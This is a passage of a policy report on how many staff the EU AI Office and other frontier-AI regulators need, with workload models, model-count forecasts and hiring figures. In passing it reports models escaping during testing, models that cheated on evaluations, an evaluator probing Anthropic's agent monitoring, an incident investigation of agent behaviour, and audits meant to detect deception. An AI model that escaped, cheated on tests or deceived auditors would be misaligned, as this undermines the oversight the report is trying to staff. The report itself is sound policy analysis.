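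The legal dispute is about the Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October because both incidents happened during testing. The outcome may depend partly on which of the models involved were already on the market, and on whether the Commission treats the escape itself as the offence or as evidence that the company's procedures for its released models are poor. The second approach looks easier to defend, but officials would need to prove much more about how the company works.

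An investigation opened in December would start about four months after the AI Office gained its powers. The Commission took slightly less than four months to open its first DSA case, against X, so the AI Office has not been unusually slow. But it would be investigating two of the largest developers at once, on an untested point of law, while its new recruits were still settling in.

### Voss's call for 200

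The first prominent staffing target came from Voss, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, first published in Euractiv in December 2024, Voss (2024) wrote that two of the AI Office's units, A2 (regulation and compliance) and A3 (AI safety), should have over 200 staff by the end of 2025.

People who quote Voss's target of 200 often omit that it covers only staff implementing the Act. Many of the office's 140 staff in 2026 work in other units, so the office is less than 70% of the way to that target. When Voss made the proposal, he counted about 30 people implementing the Act, so it meant making that group nearly seven times larger in a year.

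Voss based the number on Virkkunen's promise that the team enforcing the DSA would have 200 people by the end of 2025, and asked for the same ambition for AI. But the Commission had yet to reach that target, and nobody had shown that 200 was the right number for supervising the largest platforms, let alone for enforcing a different law on different companies.

Voss also compared the EU's staffing with that of AISI, which had grown to over 150 staff. Since only 30 people were implementing the AI Act, Voss argued that Britain had five times the EU's capacity without even having a law to enforce. The comparison is informative about testing staff, since both bodies need specialists who can evaluate frontier models, but it is less useful for estimating the total staff a regulator needs. AISI does research that a regulator might not need to repeat, which would lower the total, while the AI Office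 has to write guidance, review copyright summaries and prepare cases for court, which would raise it. The article gives no estimate of either effect.

Voss gave reasons to expect a heavy workload, including the range of systemic risks, the legal questions and the speed of the technology. Those reasons support a team larger than 30, but they would support 120 or 300 about equally well.

### The 100 and 200 attributed to Bengio and Schaake

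According to GPAI Oversight, a website without named authors, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 in the full team implementing the Act. Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, both helped lead the drafting of the safety part of the GPAI Code of Practice.

This is a weak source for a claim about two well-known people, and anyone using the numbers should first find a statement by Bengio or Schaake. The website's short summary gives the figures but doesn't show how they were calculated. If the attribution is correct, the figures are best described as expert judgment. Bengio and Schaake would be well placed to make that judgment, since they spent months working out what developers should do under the Code and so had a good idea of what officials would have to check.

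The target of 100 staff for the safety unit is the more useful of the two because the unit's current size is known. Reaching it would mean making the unit roughly two and a half times as large. The figure of 200 is close enough to Voss's that one may have influenced the other, so they are independent evidence only if they came from separate reasoning.

### Pour Demain's 160 by 2030

Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, called for at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models by 2030. According to Christoph's May 2026 summary of its report, Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. The summary doesn't list tasks or hours, so readers cannot tell from it whether the figure of 160 came from a workload calculation, the size of other regulators or Pour Demain's own judgment.

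Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to reach the same number by 2030, according to AI Founders. The signatories endorsed an existing figure, so the letter shows support for the proposal but isn't a second estimate.

Going from 36 people to 160 between mid-2026 and mid-2030 would take a net gain of 31 people a year. The real gap may be smaller, because the 36 exclude lawyers in the regulation and compliance unit who also help supervise GPAI models. The long deadline makes this target easier to meet than Voss's but harder to assess, because nobody knows how many developers or models the office will be supervising in four years.

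In 2025 Transformer discussed whether 160 staff would be enough for the whole AI Office. Pour Demain's 160 would all work on GPAI supervision, so an office with 160 staff in total would fall well short of Pour Demain's figure for GPAI supervision.

### The Commission's own estimates

In early 2024 the Commission gave its first public estimate for the whole AI Office, telling national governments that it would need about 100 staff, 80 from outside the Commission and 20 transferred from within it, according to Euronews (2024). Denmark, Finland and Sweden wanted assurance that the office would have enough people, and were among the countries that asked how the Commission would pay for them. The Commission replied that it was not counting on additional money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027.

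The office passed 100 people by mid-2025, but whether the Commission kept to this plan depends on how one reads it. Voss understood it as a promise that the 80 new recruits would implement the AI Act, and complained that the office had spread its staff across international work and other projects. The Euronews report doesn't settle the disagreement because it gives only the total, not the number of staff on each task.

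In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission produced a more precise estimate, the closest to a calculation among the published figures. It estimated the staff needed to supervise AI systems built by model providers and those inside very large platforms. The AI Office would need 53 more FTEs to do this, while national authorities would need 117 between them if they kept the task.

Spread evenly, 117 FTEs would be just over four for each of the 27 member states. A central team would need fewer people because 27 separate authorities would each need someone who understood the same few chatbots. By the Commission's figures, centralising the work would save 64 FTEs, or 55%. The real saving may be smaller, because the amended law expects national authorities to help the Commission, for example with on-site investigations, and the AI Office's headcount would not include those hours. The European Central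 Bank's headcount similarly excludes the national staff on its joint supervisory teams.

The slides refer readers to a financial statement and a staff working document for the details. They don't show how many systems the Commission expected to supervise or how many hours it allowed for each, so the estimate can't be checked from the slides alone. It is still easier to test later than a round number for a whole unit, because it covers a named task and uses FTEs.

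| Proposal | Staff | What they would do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2024 | About 100 | Run the whole AI Office | Unexplained plan |
| Voss, 2024 | Over 200 by end of 2025 | Compliance and safety units | Comparison |
| Attributed to Bengio and Schaake | 100 and 200 | Safety unit, and all AI Act implementation | Apparently judgment |
| Commission, 2025 | 53 extra FTEs | Supervise certain AI systems centrally | Estimate for a defined task |
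| Commission, 2025 | 117 FTEs | The same task done nationally | Estimate for a defined task |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | At least 160 by 2030 | Supervise GPAI models | Unclear |

The outside proposals all call for more staff, and they share the judgment that 30 or 40 people are too few to oversee the most advanced models. The Commission's figure of 53 doesn't contradict that judgment, because it concerns other work. Averaging the proposals to get a figure of about 180 would be a mistake, because they cover different groups of people at different dates and at least one is based on a target for another law.

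### How the Commission has answered its critics

The Commission has mostly replied by describing its resources. In response to revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen answered with the figures of 140 and 40, stressed the safety unit's technical skills, and said the EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support. She added that once the powers took effect in August, companies would have to answer requests and, where necessary, give access to their models.

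The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and it can now call on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel. In July 2025 it also invited outside bids for €9 million of technical work on assessing and monitoring the systemic risks of GPAI models, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*.

These are reasonable answers to the complaint that the office lacks expertise, but not to the complaint that it lacks people. Virkkunen's reply, as Agence Europe reported it, did not compare the safety unit's size with its workload, though the Commission's critics have not measured that workload either. Compulsory access to models helps officials learn more, but it also gives them more to examine.

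National governments also asked whether the AI Office would be independent enough and whether it should become a separate agency. The Commission replied in its December 2025 slides that it already enforces competition law and other digital laws without a separate agency. It also argued that the independence rules for national authorities do not apply to the AI Office in the same way, since the Act itself gives the office its role. These arguments answer the legal question better than the practical one, because an office inside the Commission could face the same trade pressure over American AI companies that critics suspected in the X case, however many people it hired.

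## How can the staff needed to track frontier AI be estimated?

The FDA's workload method can also be used to estimate the staff needed to track frontier AI. Analysts count the companies, models, incidents and guidance documents the regulator will deal with in a year. They then add the people whose work doesn't depend on those counts, remove double counting, and add support staff. Unlike the FDA, a regulator of frontier AI has almost no records of staff time, so it must start with assumptions and replace them as evidence comes in.

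### A hypothetical regulator of eight companies

Every input in this example is an assumption. Each employee has 1,500 hours a year for this work after holidays, training and administration.

| Task | Calculation | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring companies | 8 companies × 5 staff | 40 |
| Reviewing models | 40 reviews × 600 hours ÷ 1,500 | 16 |
| Handling incidents | 200 incidents × 30 hours ÷ 1,500 | 4 |
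| Revising guidance | 10 revisions × 900 hours ÷ 1,500 | 6 |
| Following the technology | Fixed core | 12 |
| Subtotal | | 78 |
| Support staff | 25% of 78 | 19.5 |
| Total | | About 98 |

The figure of five staff per company is a judgment about how closely to watch, rather than a calculation from hours. One possible basis for it is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers with access like an employee's. It recommends covering at least three areas: how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it lets those agents do, and whether its models behave as intended. One specialist for each area, a team leader and an official who follows management decisions would make five. A team that size has no cover for absences and is less than half as large as the New York Fed's core teams, which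 averaged 12.

The average of 900 hours per guidance revision is based on the assumption that most revisions take about 600 hours and an occasional rewrite of a code of practice takes several thousand.

The fixed core's work stays much the same whether the regulator oversees three companies or 30. The core might have four people who follow research and incidents, six who build and maintain tests, and two who keep the counts and time records. The tests constantly need replacing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based one of its best-known measures of ability on tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), it has to build new tasks as models improve.

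Support staff include managers, lawyers who advise the whole office, and the people who run its computers and protect companies' secrets. In 2014, the New York Fed's supervision group had 138 people in management, operations and policy for about 537 others, a ratio of 26%. These figures only loosely match the example, because some of the 138 wrote policy.

The example covers monitoring but not enforcement. Checking replies to simple requests for information would add less than one FTE, assuming 40 hours for each of 30 companies, roughly the number that the AI Office first wrote to. But two contested investigations that each occupied five people for a year would raise the total from 98 to 110.

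### Removing double counting

Company monitoring and model reviews overlap the most. If the officials who follow a developer all year also review its models, analysts shouldn't count that time in both rows. With teams of five doing all 40 reviews, the regulator no longer needs the 16 separate reviewers, and the total falls to 62 × 1.25, or about 78 FTEs. (It matches the subtotal in the table only by coincidence.)

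This saving leaves the teams less time for other work. The reviews take 24,000 hours, or 40% of the eight teams' time, so the regulator would have the equivalent of three people per company for everything else.

Incidents and guidance can also overlap with company monitoring, since the team that monitors a company will probably ask the first questions after an accident. Analysts can avoid most double counting by assigning each task to one row in advance and asking staff to record their time the same way. They also have to avoid counting leave twice. The 1,500 hours already exclude it, so the 25% for support should cover only other staff.

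### How many models will there be?

The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, is an obvious starting point for counting models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

Kumar and Manning started with the world's total AI computation and worked down to individual models. Records of past training suggested that this total was growing by a factor of 6.3 a year, while an analysis of chip supply and AI developers' share of it suggested a factor of 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a central estimate of about 4.1. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the computation to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research and to running models for users.

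Next they divided the training computation among models of different sizes. They sorted models into bands, each covering a tenfold range of size, and found that each band used roughly ten times as much computation in total as the band below it. In 2023, for example, models at least a tenth the size of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 90% of the total. The largest model's share had varied widely from year to year, so they let it range from about 5% to 50%.

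A computer then drew models at random from each band until they had used up the band's computation, and counted how many exceeded the threshold. Kumar and Manning ran this simulation 1,000 times with different growth rates and shares. The ranges here contain the middle 90% of the results.

| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
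|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold captures more models each year because it falls further behind the leading ones. A threshold that moves with the largest model captures about 15 every year.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count of models fell within its 90% range. This is limited evidence of the method's accuracy, because they had used data from those years to set its inputs and some of the ranges were wide. For example, the range for models above 10^24 FLOP in 2023 was 13 to 44, and the actual number was 19.

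The research organisation Epoch AI has listed 33 models from 12 developers as above the threshold by mid-2025, plus 22 others that it could not rule out. This is consistent with the forecast of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025, but the list stops too early to test the figure for 2026. Many entries are also uncertain because Epoch AI often infers a model's training computation from its test scores when the developer doesn't disclose enough. On models with known figures, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Several models on the list have estimates of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so some could be below the threshold.

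The total for 2028 could be higher or lower than 165. Kumar and Manning expected their medians to be somewhat low because they relied on a database that includes only notable models. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. It also found that developers increasingly withhold details such as the size of their models and training data, which will make later counts less certain.

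Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is only modest evidence that either is right. Epoch AI's slow and fast scenarios gave about 10 and 80 models, and a staffing plan should allow for that range.

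### Which models need a full review?

The forecast of 165 counts every model ever released above the threshold, including those hardly anyone still uses, but a regulator's yearly workload depends on how many new models arrive. The medians imply about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028, so 40 reviews a year is a plausible figure for the period. Reviewing every model above the threshold each year, at 600 hours each, would take 66 reviewers in 2028, compared with about 19 for new models alone.

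Some of the new models will fall outside the law. Kumar and Manning note that the EU wouldn't regulate a model available only in China. It is also unclear whether a video generator counts as general-purpose, and three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list generate video.

Other models may need a review even if they are below the threshold or missing from public lists. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could place ESM3, a model for protein research, in the systemic-risk category even though its training used only about 10^24 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that legal thresholds ignore inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A smaller model can therefore stay below the thresholds and still reach frontier performance if its developer lets it compute for longer on each task. Developers also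 have unreleased models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST, its parent body.

Even a complete list would depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules provide no independent technical way to verify a company's figure for training computation. Someone in the fixed core therefore has to check whether the reported figures are plausible.

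The regulator must also decide what counts as one model. Epoch AI doesn't separately count versions built on a model already in its list. OpenAI released five models between 3 September and 17 November 2026, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A separate 600-hour review of each would require staff to do two person-years of work in eleven weeks. If several came from the same training run, one full review and a few short checks might be enough.

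### How long does a review take?

The time a review takes depends on how sure the regulator wants to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. In the lightest, a small team tests one system for a few weeks or months and trusts much of what the company tells it. This audit could find an obvious dangerous ability, but not deliberate concealment. At the next level, auditors spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff. The two highest levels, neither of which was feasible in January 2026, involve years of oversight, and the top one is meant to detect active deception.

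Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a light audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. If a post costs $300,000 a year, those prices would pay for 1,500 to 3,000 hours of work on a light audit and at least 5,000 on a moderate one. The actual hours are probably lower, because the prices presumably also cover computing and overheads.

Two investigations inside AI companies provide more direct figures. In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, as Charnock and colleagues describe. That summer, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face hack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*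 (2026). They had planned to spend two days there, but needed further visits to resolve questions about their draft report.

Dividing an institute's total staff hours by the number of models it has tested gives an upper limit on the staff time needed per model. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models in two years. If 100 people had worked there throughout, that would be about 10,000 hours per model. The real figure is lower because the institute started with fewer people and also does general research.

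| Work | Published effort | Approximate staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Testing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring | 1 person, 3 weeks | 120 |
| Investigating one incident at OpenAI | 3 people, 6 days | 144 |
| Light audit | $300,000–$600,000 | 1,500–3,000 |
| Moderate audit | $1 million or more | 5,000 or more |
| All of AISI's technical work, per model | 100 people, 2 years, 30 models | 10,000 |

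Outside evaluators' deadlines are a poor guide to the hours a review needs, because they reflect how long developers were willing to wait. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers gave evaluators from less than a week to more than 20 working days before a release. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

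The 600 hours in the example would cover four people for four weeks, which is less than even a light audit at those prices. Raising every review to 1,500 hours would increase the total from 98 FTEs to about 128. But not all 40 models need the same depth. Suppose the regulator spends 1,500 hours on each of the 15 models closest to the frontier and has four people check each of the other 25 for a week, at 150 hours per model. The reviews then take 26,250 hours, or 17.5 FTEs, and the total is about 99. It stays close to the original 98 only because the regulator has decided that a short check is enough for most models.

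The allowance of 30 hours per incident also looks low beside the 144 hours spent at OpenAI, but the two are compatible if serious incidents are rare. Ten investigations of 144 hours and 190 minor reports of 24 hours would total 6,000 hours, as in the example. But the 144 hours cover only the time on site, and the investigators could not question the model involved. They also gave much of the analysis to AI. Semafor reported that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, "semi-jokingly" called the work a "slop-vestigation" for that reason. A regulator that has to prove its findings in court would need longer. If each serious case took 1,000 hours, incidents would require almost 10 FTEs instead of four.

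Better figures would be easy to collect if evaluators published their hours. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, already asks developers to state how much time their safety teams had to consider the results before the model's release, for example in days or full-time equivalents. Regulators could also ask how much time was spent on the tests.

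### Which inputs matter most?

Analysts can test how much each input affects the staffing estimate by changing one at a time while holding the others constant. The low and high values here are also assumptions, although some have a basis in practice. For instance, American nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors, and Epoch AI lists 12 developers.

| Input | Low | Example | High | Total FTEs, low to high |
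|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff per company | 2 | 5 | 15 | 68–198 |
| Hours per model review | 150 | 600 | 3,000 | 83–178 |
| Companies | 4 | 8 | 12 | 73–123 |
| Hours per incident | 10 | 30 | 150 | 94–118 |
| Model reviews | 15 | 40 | 60 | 85–108 |
| Fixed core | 8 | 12 | 25 | 93–114 |
| Support staff | 15% | 25% | 40% | 90–109 |
| Guidance revisions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 94–105 |

The estimate depends most on the size of the teams assigned to each company. Teams of 15, a size between the New York Fed's core teams and its full teams with specialists, would double the total to about 198 staff. The number of model reviews has been carefully forecast, but going from 15 reviews to 60 changes the total by only 23. A regulator with a week to improve its estimate should use it to work out how closely to watch each company and how deep a review should go.

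Combining all the low values gives a total of about 25, and combining all the high ones gives about 500. That range is too wide to be useful, and every input is unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. It is better to give each value a probability, as in this simplified case:

- Staff per company: a 25% chance of 2, a 50% chance of 5 and a 25% chance of 15.
- Hours per review: a 25% chance of 150, a 50% chance of 600 and a 25% chance of 3,000.

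If the two inputs are independent and everything else stays the same, there are nine possible totals. The median is still 98 FTEs, and the total has about an 88% chance of being between 68 and 198. The average is higher, at 131, because the inputs can be far above the example's values but not far below them. A regulator that budgets for the middle value of every input will therefore tend to have too few people when its guesses are wrong.

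This range includes both the 100 staff attributed to Bengio and Schaake and the 160 proposed by Pour Demain, but this is weak support for either figure because those proposals cover different work.

### Using expert judgment

Until there are time records, the probabilities have to come from people's judgment. Epoch AI, for example, asked 13 of its staff in March 2025 to each give a median and a likely range for two inputs to its forecast: investment in the largest training run in 2028 and the number of models close to the frontier in 2027. The researchers compared the answers with past trends. They also worked out how much electricity their projected training runs would need in 2030, found the amount unreasonably high, and lowered their investment figures.

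A regulator could do the same for staff hours. It would describe one review precisely, including the tests, the interviews and the report, and ask people who have done similar work at AISI, METR and AI companies how many hours it would take. They should answer separately before they discuss it, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the rest. The regulator should choose people from several organisations, because colleagues often make the same mistakes, and keep the estimates so that it can later check which were accurate and who made them.

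### How often to recalculate

A regulator could update its counts of companies, models and incidents every three months, because these change fastest and a leading model may have a successor by then. Updating the hours spent per item twice a year is more realistic, because a meaningful figure requires enough finished cases. The regulator can review the structure of the whole estimate once a year, before its budget request, and sooner if the law changes.

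New records shouldn't replace the old estimate all at once, because the first few reviews may be unusual. A simple way to blend them is

**new estimate = (old estimate × its weight + total hours recorded) ÷ (weight + number of reviews recorded).**

The weight is the number of finished reviews that the old estimate counts as. If the experts' guess of 600 hours per review counts as five reviews, and the first five finished reviews average 1,000 hours, the new estimate is 800 hours. That raises the example's total from 98 to about 104 FTEs. After 20 finished reviews with the same average, the estimate would be 920 hours and the experts' guess would have little effect.

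### Past hours and new work

For model reviews, the evidence largely supports the objection that past hours are a poor guide because the next model may be nothing like the last one. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain types of malicious request. If that part of a review had taken 25 hours for one model, it would have taken 1,000 for the other, which is more than the example allows for the entire review.

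Checking results can also take longer as models improve. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes test runs that appeared successful until evaluators found that the model had cheated. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises AISI's warning that developers and policymakers could underestimate models if they rely on evaluations with smaller computing budgets. Larger budgets allow longer runs, which produce more records for staff to read.

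A regulator can limit the hours by deciding in advance when to stop. It might spend 100 hours trying to break a model's safeguards and, if they hold, report that they held for that long. This keeps the workload predictable, but a 100-hour result becomes less reassuring as attackers become more capable. The regulator therefore also needs to hold some staff time in reserve. Leaving a tenth of it unassigned at the start of the year would free about ten people in the example, which is enough for a few unexpectedly long reviews but not for all reviews to take 40 times as long.

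The objection is less serious for the rest of the estimate. Company teams make up just over half of the 78 FTEs, and their size doesn't depend on how long the last review took.

### Risk and the number of models

The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may double between 2026 and 2028, but the risk won't necessarily double, because many of the additional models will be well behind the frontier. Risk can also grow while the number of models close to the largest stays the same, at perhaps 15 a year, because newer models can be more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, could break into AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine whole companies, because harm can also come from a company's security, management and internal use of AI. The Hugging Face hack is an example of such harm.

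A regulator should assign staff according to risk rather than the number of models. It can choose which models get a full review and which companies get a large team, and then use the counts to work out how many people it needs. The 40 staff assigned to companies in the example could form two teams of 11 for the most worrying developers, two teams of five and four teams of two, which would change the work considerably without changing the total. The regulator has to judge which developers are most worrying separately from this calculation, and it should explain that judgement publicly, since a company monitored by a small team has an interest in keeping the team small.

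### What would one more official achieve?

An estimate of 98 FTEs shows how many people a chosen amount of work takes. It doesn't show that the work is worth paying for, or that the regulator should stop at 98. To find the value of one more reviewer, analysts have to estimate

**yearly benefit = extra reviews × chance of finding a serious problem × chance that the company fixes it in time × harm avoided.**

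One more official has time for 2.5 reviews a year, at 600 hours each. If each review has a 10% chance of finding a serious problem that the company had missed, and the company fixes half of those problems in time, the official prevents one problem every eight years. At $300,000 a year, each problem prevented costs $2.4 million, so hiring the official is worthwhile if the average harm avoided is greater than that. If the chance of finding a problem is 1% instead of 10%, the cost rises to $24 million.

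Little evidence exists on that chance. In three weeks, METR's single evaluator at Anthropic found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about, so the first hours of outside scrutiny can be very productive. Reviewers may find less in later hours, because the obvious weaknesses will be gone. A regulator can measure this by recording what reviewers found and how many hours each review took. If a fourth week of testing rarely adds anything, the regulator can move those hours to another company.

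The same calculation can also estimate how much work a fixed number of people can do. Stan counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit. Under the example's assumptions, and with support staff from elsewhere, they could provide the fixed core, do all 40 reviews and assign one official to each of the eight companies, but nobody would be left for incidents or guidance. If they reviewed only the 15 models closest to the frontier, they could assign two officials to each company and two to incidents, but 25 new models would go unreviewed.

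## Why is it hard to hire and keep the specialists?

A staffing estimate is useful only if the regulator can fill the posts and keep people in them. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that the AI Office planned to recruit 35 more people by the end of the year, which would bring its staff to about 160. In 2026 the Commission still put the total at "more than 140", according to Agence Europe. The office probably hired fewer people than it planned, lost some existing staff, or both.

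Transformer also found two senior posts empty, and both took a long time to fill. Matthieu Delescluse became head of the AI safety unit in December 2025, 18 months after the office opened, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The unit therefore had no permanent head while outside experts drafted the GPAI Code of Practice. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant a year later. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the appointment about 20 months after applications closed, as enforcement was beginning.

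The terms for less senior posts have hardly changed. The AI Office advertised about 40 contract jobs in July 2026, but hiring is spread over 2027 and depends on that year's budget, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). These recruits had therefore not started when enforcement began.

### Two sets of terms

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits from the same small group of specialists on different terms, set out in its *Expression of Interest* and on its *Careers* page. The AI Office's call gives no salaries, but a Joint Research Centre (2026) advertisement for another Commission job shows the basic pay for the same grade.

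| | AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay, technical staff | €53,000–77,000 basic, plus any allowances | £65,000–145,000 (about €74,000–165,000) |
| Nationality | EU citizens only | Almost any, for technical roles |
| Languages | Two official EU languages | No second language listed |
| Selection | Form, database registration, multiple-choice tests, interview | CV and statement, one or two skills assessments, two to four interviews |
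| Expected stay | One-year contract, extendable to six years in total | At least two years, in one advertisement |

At 2025 exchange rates, AISI's lowest technical salary is almost as high as the top of the AI Office's basic pay scale. The difference in take-home pay is smaller, because AI Office staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and may receive an allowance for living abroad, according to the European Commission. AISI can pay more because it adds a "technical allowance" to the ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, this allowance is £70,395, almost half of the total salary.

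Neither body pays nearly as much as the companies. Transformer reported that technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and $1 million is about five times AISI's top salary of £145,000. An older advertisement on the job site Jobijoba listed the same top salary, so inflation has since reduced its value.

Some specialists accept the pay cut because they want the work. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he describes unusually direct influence on policy and access to senior decision makers. A regulator can offer both more easily than a company, but only if its managers listen to the specialists they hire.

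**Slow recruitment.** Transformer reported that hiring at the AI Office took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Under the 2026 call, applicants fill in a form and register in a central EU database. When a post opens, officials search for the best matches, who may have to take the tests and attend an interview. Passing does not guarantee a job. Someone who applied at the September deadline would wait about four months for a job starting in January 2027, or about 15 months for one starting in December 2027.

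AISI's selection process may not be quick either, but it includes coding exercises and technical interviews, which are closer to the job than a multiple-choice test. Even with freer rules, AISI isn't always hiring. Its careers page listed no open technical roles in November 2026.

**Nationality.** The citizenship rule excludes American, British, Indian and Chinese researchers unless they also hold an EU passport. Transformer also found informal pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, which narrows the choice further. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small. Many people in that pool move to the United States or work in cities such as London and Paris.

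AISI can sponsor visas for technical staff, but security vetting limits how much this helps. The two more common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher arriving from Canada could start unclassified work at once but might wait two years to join a project involving secret intelligence.

**The contracts are short.** The AI Office asks specialists to move to Brussels for a job that may last only a year. Contract staff can stay for at most six years, so a team made up entirely of them must replace a sixth of its members each year to stay the same size, even if the Commission renews every contract and nobody resigns. The AI Office could apparently offer a longer first contract without a change in the law, because the Joint Research Centre offered 36 months for a job in the same legal category.

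**Skills go out of date.** AISI gives its staff a training budget and five days a year for learning, about 2% of their working time. It also tries to recruit people before it needs them. Its *Expression of Interest* is for people whose skills fit none of its current teams and who could investigate misbehaviour by AI agents more than a year from now.

The AI Office's call lists ten specialties for technologists, from testing models to the chips they run on. The 40 posts also cover lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so some specialties may get only one or two people. If one of these specialists resigns, the office could lose its only expert on a subject, even though its headcount barely changes.

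### The FAA hired more inspectors and still shrank

The FAA's *AVS Workforce Plan FY 2025* called for aggressive hiring of safety inspectors. The following year's plan showed that the agency had recruited hundreds of people but ended the year with fewer than it started with.

| Inspectors | 2024 actual | 2025 plan | 2025 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 279 | 442 | 338 |
| Lost | 286 | About 295 | 424 |
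| Change | −7 | About +147 | −86 |

The planned loss of 295 is the FAA's average forecast for the next ten years, not a forecast for 2025. The FAA hired 59 more inspectors than in 2024, but it lost 138 more. Even if it had recruited all 442, the workforce would have grown by only 18.

The agency did worse with engineers, hiring 60 of a planned 125 while 91 left. Ryan reports in *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* that 4,086 inspectors and 728 engineers remained. Annual losses were therefore about 10% for inspectors and 12% for engineers.

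The FAA expects inspector losses to fall back to an average of 292 a year, and 2025 may prove unusually bad. But it wants 4,888 inspectors by 2035. To replace those who leave and add about 80 a year, it would have to hire around 372 inspectors a year for a decade, more than it hired in either 2024 or 2025.

### How many recruits would the AI Office need?

Suppose the Commission wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow in four years from about 40 people to 160, the number in the open letter that AI Founders reported. That is a net gain of 30 a year, but the office also has to replace everyone who leaves. If recruits join at the end of each year,

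**staff at year end = staff at start × (1 − loss rate) + recruits.**

If a team of 40 loses 10% of its staff each year and recruits 39 people a year, it grows to about 75, 106, 135 and then 160 over four years. If it loses 20% a year, it needs 49 recruits a year to reach about 160 in the same time.

| Share of staff who leave each year | Recruits a year | Recruits over four years | Recruits a year, allowing for training |
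|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 120 | 34 |
| 10% | 39 | 156 | 46 |
| 20% | 49 | 195 | 59 |

The last column assumes that new staff do half as much work as experienced colleagues during their first year. At 10% losses, a team of 160 that includes 39 newcomers can do the work of only about 141 experienced people. To do the work of 160 experienced people, the office would have to hire 46 people a year and end up with about 183 staff.

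The figure of one half is only a guess. The FAA's initial training lasts between one and 15 weeks, depending on the specialty, and 15 weeks is already 29% of a year. No established course teaches people to supervise an AI developer, so a new official would learn much of the job from colleagues.

Training recruits is hardest at the beginning. With staff losses of 10%, the first 39 recruits would join only 36 experienced staff. If each recruit took up a fifth of a colleague's time, training would occupy the equivalent of about eight of those 36, just when the office was trying to investigate companies.

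The number of recruits the office needs also depends on when they join. If they joined at the start of each year and left at the same rate as everyone else, the office would need about 43 a year at 10% losses and 61 at 20%.

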